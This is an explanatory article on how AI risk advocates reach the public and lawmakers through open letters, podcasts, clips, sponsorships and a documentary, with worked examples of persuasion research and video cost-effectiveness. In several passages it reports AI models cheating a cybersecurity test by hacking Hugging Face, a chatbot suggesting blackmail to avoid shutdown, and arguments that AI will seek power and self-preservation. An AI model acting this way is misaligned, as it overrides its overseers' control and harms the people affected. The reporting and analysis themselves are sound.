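# How AI risk is explained to the public and to lawmakers: podcasts, interviews and the national security argument

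## Who is warning about AI, what they warn of, and how persuasion is measured

An AI risk advocate is a person or group that campaigns publicly for action against severe dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Advocates include computer scientists, non-profit organisations, former employees of AI companies and, at times, the heads of those companies. They disagree about what governments should do, but they all have a hard case to make because the events they fear most have not happened and few voters or legislators have read the technical literature behind those fears. Since 2023 they have made their case in podcasts, interviews, online videos and private briefings. Many of them present AI risk as a matter of national security, and opponents of regulation also appeal to national security.

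### The dangers

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, though definitions vary a little. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release from the campaigning non-profit Future of Life Institute, Hardin (2026) requires only that a system beat all humans at most cognitive tasks. Nobody has yet built a superintelligent system, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*.

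Misuse is harm that people intentionally cause with AI, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian state espionage group that used the company's Claude models to automate and speed up much of its hacking. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and embassies.

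Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. In the nearest real case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain material that would raise their scores, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, objected to the word "rogue" because people had given the agent a task and it cheated (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). That is fair, but many safety researchers worry about exactly this kind of system, which pursues an assigned goal by means nobody wanted. A better reason for caution about calling this case a loss of control is the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with advice from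 nominees of more than 30 countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI regained control. They also judged that AI systems at the time could not cause such a loss, but their evidence stopped before December 2025.

Extinction risk is the danger that AI kills everyone. Many writers prefer "existential risk", which also covers permanent ruin short of extinction. There are only scenarios for how extinction might happen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described two in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. An AI that found humans in its way might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or it might hack early-warning systems to start a nuclear war. He added that current systems do not raise this fear, and that he thinks human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two. According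 to Mediafax's *Cât de real este riscul ca inteligența artificială să distrugă omenirea*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined similar scenarios and found extinction by nuclear weapons unfeasible in the cases they studied, but could not rule out extinction through biotechnology or deliberate changes to the atmosphere. An AI would also need considerable power to act in the physical world, and people might notice in time to stop it.

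Extinction is an outcome, and misuse and loss of control are possible causes of it. Public speakers often group all three under "AI risk", but a listener can accept one without accepting the others.

### From an open letter to a public quarrel

The campaign in its present form began on 22 March 2023, some four months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by early May, and the later total was 31,810. The laboratories did not pause, and Elon Musk, who signed, now owns an AI company.

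In May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made no specific demands, which helps to explain how company heads could sign it. The Los Angeles Times was immediately suspicious, asking in the rest of the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

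The demands had hardened by 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the book argues that AI ability is not capped at the human level, that the goals engineers train into a system will not remain the goals that matter once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the system's plan because they "grow" neural networks instead of designing them. If all this is true, it does not matter which company or country first builds superintelligence with present methods, hence the title. Much of the dispute is over the claim about goals. Bengio and colleagues trace expert disagreement on loss of control to different expectations about what future systems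 will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that hundreds of public figures called on 22 October 2025 for a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. Under their statement, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The signers included Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the total number of signers above 50,000. Russell signed, but Hardin quotes him as saying that the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

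In 2026 some of the warnings about AI came from inside the companies building it. In July more than 1,000 technology employees, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* reported that his post had more than 70 million views, while Mediafax reported over 100 million in a single day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions), put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according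 to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Amodei then published an essay in which he asked the industry to slow down. The Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports his most concrete claim, that AI agents acting together could be capable of seizing the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months, unless companies put more work into safeguards. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with him. President Trump disagreed, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president and arguing that casting doubt on AI could help China.

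### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain

Yudkowsky, Soares, the Future of Life Institute and the British group ControlAI want governments to stop superintelligence, at least for now. They depend on donations and attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profits and grants concerned with existential risk. Two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, and opponents conclude that the movement promotes rules that favour the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises OpenAI, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but he concedes that many of them risk being "too cozy" with the companies. A halt to all work on superintelligence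 would hardly help a company that is racing to build it. The suspicion is more plausible for milder proposals, which a rich company can afford to obey but a small one perhaps cannot.

Some advocates call for testing, disclosure and standards. After the Hugging Face break-in, Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI pointed out to Booth that the law required OpenAI to reveal very little. California and New York require large developers to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Some of these advocates work for organisations that test AI models and would gain business if testing became compulsory. The details of their proposals therefore deserve close scrutiny, but the gap in the law exists regardless of their interests.

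Hinton, Bengio and Russell are the scientists journalists quote most often. None of them runs a large AI company, so they have less money at stake, but they are not neutral, since all three signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. Such experts also disagree on the odds. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. Estimates this far apart show how worried each speaker is, and they are not based on past cases because there are none.

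The motives of company heads are the hardest to read. Sceptics note that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders spoke up in September 2026, and that a frightening product also looks like a powerful one. But Business Today reported that the call for a slowdown led many investors to sell, and prices fell. Coxon gave up his job and insisted that the warnings were no stunt. Still, a leading company might gain from a slowdown that also bound its rivals. A company's lobbying is probably better evidence of its motives than its chief executive's statements. Altman endorsed a slower pace, but the Inquirer names OpenAI among the backers of super PACs (American political funds that may spend without limit) that attack the safety movement as "doomers". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, says OpenAI also lobbied to weaken it.

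Critics who think the warnings are exaggerated also differ among themselves. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, and he has his own super PAC. Academic critics have less to gain. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing in Canberra, calls the percentages "absolutely unscientific" and thinks the situation is manageable, but he too wants governments to regulate. Michael Vermeer of RAND objects that some of the predictions rest on so many untestable assumptions that discussing them begins to resemble a discussion about faith. Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, complains that money on both sides has polarised policymakers while harm to civil rights needs their attention. According to the Inquirer, most experts in universities and industry see no scientific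 support for claims of imminent danger to all of humanity. Someone who accepts that could still think it worth preparing for a later danger.

### Persuasion, framing and salience

All these speakers want to change minds, whether by persuasion or by framing. Persuasion, in the strict sense, changes what someone believes, while framing changes which considerations matter most to them. Political psychologists often model an attitude as a weighted sum of beliefs, where each weight is how much that belief matters to the person.

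Suppose a campaign wants a law that would make companies put new AI models through safety tests before release. One voter judges the law on two counts. On a scale from −5 to +5 she rates its effect on safety at +4 and its effect on economic growth at −3. Safety has 40% of the weight in her judgement and growth 60%, so her verdict is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−3) = −0.2, and she narrowly opposes the law. An advocate might persuade her that the tests work better than she thought. Her safety rating rises to +5, the sum becomes +0.2, and she comes round. Or the advocate might present AI as a threat to the safety of the state. She believes exactly what she believed before about the law's effects, but safety now has 60% of the weight, and the sum is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−3) = +1.2. Opponents can answer in kind. If they make her think about falling behind China, the weights may swing back. (Scholars of international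 relations use the term securitization for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.)

Opinion also differs from salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Both findings can be true, because people may sincerely hold a view they seldom think about. A legislator who ignores such a view risks little at the next election.

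### What each method can establish

The invented campaign first polls 1,000 randomly chosen adults and finds that 70% favour the testing law, with a sampling error of about 3 points either way. When asked to name the country's most important problem, 2% mention AI. The campaign now knows that the opinion is common and its salience is low, but not what would change either.

Wording also affects poll results, and people can misinterpret the figures. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% may include people with no opinion and people who want some rules but would still like their country to reach superintelligence first.

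The campaign runs a focus group with eight people for an hour and a half. Five say that "superintelligence" sounds like a film, and one asks who would carry out the tests. Focus groups help find words that confuse people and objections that no pollster thought to ask about. They don't show how many voters share these reactions, and one confident talker can sway the rest of the group.

The campaign next runs a message test. It shows 1,000 people two short texts, one about hostile states stealing AI models and one about AI escaping control, and asks which makes the better case for the law. Sixty percent choose the text about hostile states and 40% choose the other. (MaxDiff is a version of this test for longer lists.) But respondents have only said which text they find convincing, and many of them already favoured the law. People are not very good at judging what would change their own minds,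 let alone other people's.

The campaign needs a survey experiment to measure how much a text changes opinion. It divides 3,000 people at random into three groups of 1,000. Support for the law is 70% in the group that reads nothing about AI, 75% in the group that reads about hostile states, and 76% in the group that reads about loss of control. Because the groups are random, the campaign can attribute the 5-point difference between the first two to the text about hostile states, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The 1-point difference between the two texts is well within the range of chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that the text that won the message test by 20 points changes opinion more than the other.

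The same experiment can help separate persuasion from framing if the campaign also asks people what they believe. If 40% of every group expects the law to prevent serious accidents, the texts have probably changed which considerations matter to readers without changing that belief. If the figure were 50% among readers of one text and 40% in the other groups, persuasion would be the better explanation. Asking people to name the most important problem would also show whether salience had changed.

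Even a good experiment of this kind measures answers given a few minutes after reading, by people whom the researchers paid to read attentively and who heard no reply from the other side. To learn whether the 5 points last and lead anyone to call a legislator, the campaign would have to question the same people again some weeks later and count the calls.

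## How podcasts and online video carry the warnings, and what the attention costs

Most people hear warnings about AI secondhand or thirdhand. In *AI 2027*, a long written scenario, Kokotajlo and several co-writers imagined how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. He and the blogger Scott Alexander then explained it on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and technology executives. Drew Spartz made an animated timeline of the scenario for his YouTube channel, Species, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made a more cinematic film. Other people, including Michaël Trazzi, who hosts the podcast The Inside View, cut Kokotajlo's interviews into clips for TikTok. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) reports that he heard the Patel interview, read the scenario and watched both videos, and that he understood more each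 time.

### Guests

A host may invite someone she already follows. Shapira, in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, says that the journalist Claire Berlinski had been sending readers to his podcast, Doom Debates, before she asked him to address her weekly online symposium. A guest may also come for a fee. Shapira, in *Watch the Eliezer Yudkowsky vs. Secret AI Lab Director Debate*, announced that an anonymous man had paid Yudkowsky $10,000 to debate him on YouTube. The man argued that "everyone dies" rhetoric could incite unstable people to attack AI researchers and their families, and Yudkowsky answered that extinction was too likely for him to keep quiet. The worry has some basis, since somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky's book.

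A speaker's job can matter as much as the argument. In 2022 Hubinger, then at an obscure non-profit, warned in a talk that an AI which believed it could kill us would do so, and hardly anyone noticed. In September 2026, as a team leader at Anthropic, he posted a warning on X that drew tens of millions of views, according to Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;* By then AI agents had also broken into company servers and the public was more anxious, so his new job was not the only difference. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's salience rose as much in one week around Coxon's resignation as in the whole year before. No campaign had paid for that attention, but the speakers may profit from it. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*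 notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect major podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though it adds that this does not invalidate their warnings.

### Clips

A podcast may run for two or three hours, and many more people see a piece of it than the whole. Editors pick passages that make sense alone and post them as clips where strangers will come across them. Trazzi has aimed to post one clip a day. He gave figures for his most popular one in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a forum post that tries to put a price on such videos. The clip had 1.4 million views, about 217,000 people watched all of it, and 11,000 began to follow him. He found that clips of 10 to 20 seconds did badly and that most of his watch time came from clips of one to four minutes.

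The most widely viewed clips are not necessarily about catastrophe. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, Shapira interviewed two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs and started a podcast about AI. They have about 30,000 followers across their accounts and have turned down AI companies as sponsors. Their clip about ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins reached 1 million views, and another about a protest over AI at a film premiere reached 2 million.

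A video's title also affects how many people watch it. Spartz told a meeting of video makers in Berkeley about his film on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the film went on to get 10 million views. The detail was real, but a viewer who saw only the title would have had a distorted idea of the experiment.

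### Whose audience

Specialist shows reach few people, but some of those people may end up working on the problem. Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at social gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they work in the field because of his videos.

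Abramovitch and Chen disagreed about whether to include Patel's show in their ranking. Chen wanted it in because Patel's listeners are unusually powerful and include heads of state. Abramovitch kept it out because few of the episodes are about AI safety and nobody in his informal survey had mentioned Patel. An advocate who wants to influence a government might still prefer an hour on Patel's show to a year of specialist interviews.

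To reach the general public, advocates have approached popular science channels. The Inquirer reports that these include Veritasium, which has more than 20 million YouTube subscribers. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, has appeared at least twice on Bill Maher's television show.

Conservative and religious audiences need other messengers. Shapira interviewed Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, a Catholic couple with long careers in Republican politics. Brendan helped build the Tea Party movement, managed a campaign for Senator John Cornyn, and now heads the Alliance for Secure AI. Randan leads its Faith Coalition and hosts its podcast. She had paid little attention to AI until about two years earlier, when articles and podcasts about superintelligence alarmed her. Yudkowsky has also gone on the podcast of Dan Crenshaw,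 a Republican congressman from Texas. Shapira has publicly announced that he is a Republican, because he thought Democrats in Congress were making AI safety look like their own cause. This outreach is sensible if one party controls the White House, as Shapira points out, but it is hard to show that it has persuaded any Republicans.

### Paying for an audience

An organisation without an audience can pay to reach someone else's. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million, and an episode of SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million, more than 200 times the total for ControlAI's channel. Many of those viewers would have watched SciShow whatever the subject, and sponsors pay to reach that existing audience.

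In the discussion of Abramovitch and Chen's post, Spartz said that a long video typically earns roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views from YouTube's own advertisements. Sponsors pay five to ten times as much, so a video with a million views might bring in $30,000 to $70,000. At those rates, 1.8 million views would cost between $54,000 and $126,000, although a whole sponsored episode may cost more than an ordinary mention. Short clips earn 10 to 100 times less per view.

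A host can take a sponsor's money and still disagree with its message. Hank Green, who took ControlAI's money for SciShow, told the Inquirer that he leans toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He has also interviewed one of the writers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was not paid to do so. His doubts may make him more credible to his viewers, but ControlAI cannot count on him to argue its case.

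These deals are part of a change of strategy. Donors had mainly paid for work aimed at universities, think tanks, AI laboratories and the federal government, but by 2026 some of the money was going to video creators. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they posted was about AI's effects on society. Other funders also pay creators, but the total is probably still much smaller than what donors spend on the earlier kinds of work.

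Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long camp for nearly 60 creators in July 2026, partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The creators lived rent-free at a conference centre in Berkeley and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. They did not have to mention AI, and the organisers worked hard to convince them of this. The organisers hoped that some of the creators would build loyal audiences and that advocates could call on those creators later. Tyler Alterman, one of the participants, argued for patience, saying that a pop star with hundreds of millions of followers would alienate many of her fans if she suddenly started to campaign about AI. On this view, a host's influence comes from everything else she talks about, and she would lose it if a campaign took over her show.

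Opponents of regulation also use paid influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found over 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, usually without disclosing it. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes influencers being offered thousands of dollars a video to warn about China.

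### The AI Doc

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* was meant to reach everyone at once. In it, the director Daniel Roher, whose wife is expecting a baby, asks AI experts and company heads whether it is a terrible time to have a child. Harris told Shapira that after ChatGPT appeared, people inside the AI laboratories called his organisation and asked it to help raise the alarm. He took the idea of a film to the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, whom he knew through *The Social Dilemma*, his earlier documentary about social media. He wanted to reach people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas. Ted Tremper, one of the producers, secured interviews with Altman and with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which a podcast host with a specialist audience would have found difficult to get.

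Few people saw the film in cinemas. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) records that it took $646,020 on its opening weekend in 786 American cinemas, about $820 per cinema, and about $1.27 million in total. At around $12 a ticket, that total means roughly 100,000 people saw it. The free trailer, which lasts a few minutes, had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

The film had reached Netflix and other services by 15 September 2026. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) says that hundreds of millions of people can now see it, but that figure counts people with access, not viewers. *The Social Dilemma*, also on Netflix, reached 100 million people, according to Shapira. Even if the new film reaches as many, its effect on opinion will be hard to separate from that of Coxon's resignation, because the film arrived on Netflix within about two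 weeks of it.

### What a dollar buys

Views are a poor basis for comparing a 30-second clip with a three-hour interview. Abramovitch and Chen wanted a common unit, of the kind that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to compare health programmes. They proposed the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, and they rank channels by how many of these each dollar produces:

(views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

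The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. The other three, audience, fidelity and alignment, are judgements. Audience is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for someone with more influence or talent. A video watched only by the American president might score a billion for audience. Fidelity measures how well a minute of the video conveys an important message. It is 1 for the average Miles video, and 0.5 if the evaluator thinks two minutes of the video are equivalent to one minute of a Miles video. Alignment runs from 1, for the message the evaluator most wants people to hear, to −1, for its opposite.

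Abramovitch and Chen count the market value of unpaid work as a cost and subtract what a channel earns. They put the costs of the podcast Cognitive Revolution at $750,000 over two years and its revenue at $500,000, so they divide by only $250,000. If the podcast had broken even, they would have had to divide by zero. Abramovitch concedes that the case "somewhat breaks" his formula.

They estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles. He had received about $300,000 in grants over three years, so they assumed $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment. They then multiplied this by weights of 1 for fidelity, 1 for alignment and 12 for audience to get 379. They gave Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, an audience weight of 4, which would reduce Miles's figure to 126.

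For comparison, a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, cost $8 million and reached 120 million people. That is 60 million minutes of viewing, or about 8 minutes per dollar. Applying an audience weight of 3, because the viewers were mostly American, raises this to 24.

| | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Audience weight | Adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar |
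|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, with Abramovitch and Chen's weight | 32 | 12 | 379 |
| Miles, with the weight for Rational Animations | 32 | 4 | 126 |
| Miles, with the weight for the Super Bowl | 32 | 3 | 95 |
| Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | 3 | 24 |

Miles comes out about 16 times as cost-effective as the Super Bowl advertisement. A factor of four comes from his lower cost per minute watched, and another factor of four from the belief that his viewers matter more. Even the fourfold cost advantage alone is impressive, since the Super Bowl figure leaves out the cost of making the advertisement.

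Abramovitch and Chen found the best results among channels that earn money and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes, not long podcasts or short clips. Chen had expected cheap videos to win, but he changed his mind because of AI in Context, the channel on which 80,000 Hours released its film of *AI 2027*. That film cost about $126,000 by their count, far more than most, and still ranked well. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing. A later estimate put the cost at about $160,000, or some 525 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The channel's second long film, about the episode in which Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, cost around $174,000 and had 2.7 million views, or about 145 viewer-minutes per dollar. The same team got very different results on similar budgets, which is a reason not to judge a channel by one success. Hank Green told his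 followers to watch the second film twice, but there was no obvious rise in its views.

### Whether the numbers hold up

Several of the inputs were wrong or doubtful. When a creator sent no data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watched 33% of each video. Trazzi objected that his most popular podcasts average 12%. For a two-hour podcast with 100,000 views, 33% gives 4 million viewer-minutes and 12% gives 1.4 million. Abramovitch replied that he had used creators' own figures wherever he could get them, and so had stopped working on a correction for length. That answers the objection for channels that sent data. Viewers watched an average of 29% and 35% of AI in Context's two films, so 33% also seems about right for films of that kind. It is probably far too high for podcasts whose hosts sent no data.

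The estimate for Miles changed the most. He wrote that his channel had 46.4 million viewer-minutes and that his appearances on Computerphile, a larger computer science channel, added an estimated 97 million. He could find only about $300,000 in funding. His figures would give around 480 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting, about 15 times the original result. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up while he worked without pay. That is reasonable, but the estimate should then also include what Computerphile spent.

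There is more reason to doubt the audience weights. Trazzi thought people named Miles first because for years he was almost the only person making such videos, and said that being named first was weak evidence that Miles's viewers are worth three times those of Rational Animations. Abramovitch admitted that his sample leaned toward San Francisco and AI safety, but he defended the weight and said it should perhaps be higher, since technically minded viewers may go on to do safety research. He and Chen had also considered using income as a rough guide, which would give the average American a weight of 7. They rejected it partly because they would rather reach a poor computer science student than a property developer in Miami.

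These weights make sense for someone who wants to recruit researchers. A campaign that wants a law passed might care more about the developer, especially if he lives in a marginal district. Self-interest can also affect the weights. Abramovitch and Chen gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall quality of 0.2, while Trazzi used the same three factors and gave it 2.7. Abramovitch invites readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights, but two people who do so may not agree on which channel deserves a grant.

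Minutes may also be the wrong thing to count. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, AI in Context had 36 and Miles had 7. Abramovitch replied that each extra minute matters only slightly less than the one before, and asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video of a minute or less. Sponsors' prices give him some support. If a view of a short clip is worth 10 to 100 times less to an advertiser, clips probably do not sell much. But unlike an advertiser, who wants a purchase, an advocate may be content if millions of people learn that the issue exists.

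Trazzi's main complaint is that people can watch a video without acting on it. In May 2025 a little-known channel, Siliconversations, released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which was entirely about using a ControlAI tool to email one's representatives. Trazzi reports more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per hundred views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but people at both organisations told him that it led to far fewer emails. He proposes multiplying views by the share of viewers who take the requested action.

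The gap is so large that the request must explain some of it, although the smaller channel may also have had keener viewers, and one person can send several emails. Abramovitch does not really disagree. He had written that he wants to buy career changes, protests and letters to governments, and that viewing time is an imperfect proxy for them. Trazzi also sees the weakness of his own proposal, because a video may be the first step toward a career change that takes years, and nobody will record that change as a response. The AI in Context team has not settled what it wants viewers to do, or how much an hour of viewing is worth, with guesses ranging from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website.

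None of these formulas measures whether viewers changed their minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works mainly through newspapers and magazines, has tried to measure this by surveying people who have read or watched its material. Its founder reported in the same discussion that on average 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still did so later. That would be a large effect, but unless the surveys had a random comparison group, other news about AI may account for some of it. The founder estimates that the group has persuaded about 1.8 million people in total. That figure depends mostly on the circulation of the newspapers and magazines, and he concedes that it may be too high.

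## How technical dangers are put into ordinary words

Advocates have to explain a danger that is partly mathematical and mostly in the future. Claire Berlinski told Shapira that people "have a lot of trouble getting this argument", and she wanted a version short enough for a stranger to follow. Speakers usually rely on the standing of the people giving the warning, an analogy, a report of something an AI system has already done, a probability, or a story with dates in it. Listeners may remember these without ever learning the longer technical claims they replace.

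### Authority

An appeal to authority replaces the modest claim that many people who understand AI systems consider loss of control a serious possibility. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recommends asking dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of laboratories and the most cited researchers don't. The question is effective because few listeners can judge the technical arguments themselves.

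Some of the evidence isn't public. Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series that Geoffrey Hinton co-founded, in November 2026. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his complaint that the companies hold the key information. He said three researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had spent weeks at Anthropic looking at private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results. Listeners can't check this evidence, so they can only decide whether to trust him. His record helps, since he co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots usable, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency.

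An appeal to authority leaves out why experts disagree. Soares wrote that almost nobody who has studied the matter thinks the danger is really small, but commenters objected that they knew of educated sceptics who put it at 1% or less. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI like Hinton, is more optimistic.

Experts also influence each other. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that he used to scare people by telling them AI might become smarter than humans within 10 years, but that Christiano's lectures had made him think of 18 months. He said he would tell this to the 27 leaders of the European Union, whom he was due to brief two days later. A leader who had read about Christiano and then heard Hinton might count two expert opinions on the timing, even though Hinton was mostly passing on Christiano's.

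Citing the heads of AI companies invites a different objection. In *Will AI Kill us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, Jon Bateman told Soares that more people probably regard the companies' talk of superintelligence as public relations and "a narrative for investors" than take it at face value. The usual reply is that people with nothing to sell say the same, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Kokotajlo and Coxon, who gave up jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Infobae cites a version of the objection that also covers non-profits, since safety organisations raise money and urgency helps them do it. But according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano told reporters that his own non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, had a chance of success closer to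 10% than to 50%, an estimate unlikely to help it raise money.

The reply makes it hard to believe that the warnings are only marketing, but it does not show that they are correct, because sincere people can all be wrong. It also does not make company heads reliable sources. Soares often points out that even the optimists who are building AI admit to a chance of about 10% that it kills everyone. Such an admission is persuasive if it harms the speaker's interests, and it is not obvious that it does.

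### Analogy

According to The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*, Soares told two of the magazine's journalists that the leading companies are on track to build machines smarter than any human at every mental task, and that if they succeed, humanity will probably end. Listeners will want to know why building such machines would lead to that outcome, and speakers use analogies to explain it.

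Soares's favourite explanation is that engineers grow an AI instead of building it. To train one, they start with a network of numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. They feed it text, and it predicts each next word. An algorithm works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the right word more likely, and shifts it a little in that direction. Later the network attempts whole tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. No one ever writes down the rules by which the finished system chooses its words or actions.

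On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Soares described AI training as a machine tuning a trillion dials a trillion times over a year, after which "the computer talks and no one really knows why". In Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he contrasted this with ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. When a chatbot threatened a reporter, its makers could not look for a setting called "threaten reporters" and switch it off.

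The numbers are slightly off, since the algorithm processes text in large batches and so turns each dial perhaps a million times. The bigger problem is that "no one really knows why" suggests engineers are helpless. They choose the data and the rewards, and they can sometimes trace bad behaviour to those choices, as OpenAI later did in part with the Hugging Face attack. The word "grown" also makes people think of an organism, which has survival instincts because its ancestors survived, whereas an AI has its parameters because they scored well. Hinton's comparison of current AI to a cute tiger cub has the same flaw. His actual argument, in Digital Watch's summary, is that AI systems will develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, since these help with almost any other goal. A tiger is dangerous for other reasons, and because everyone knows a cub will grow up, the comparison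 makes the danger from AI seem inevitable.

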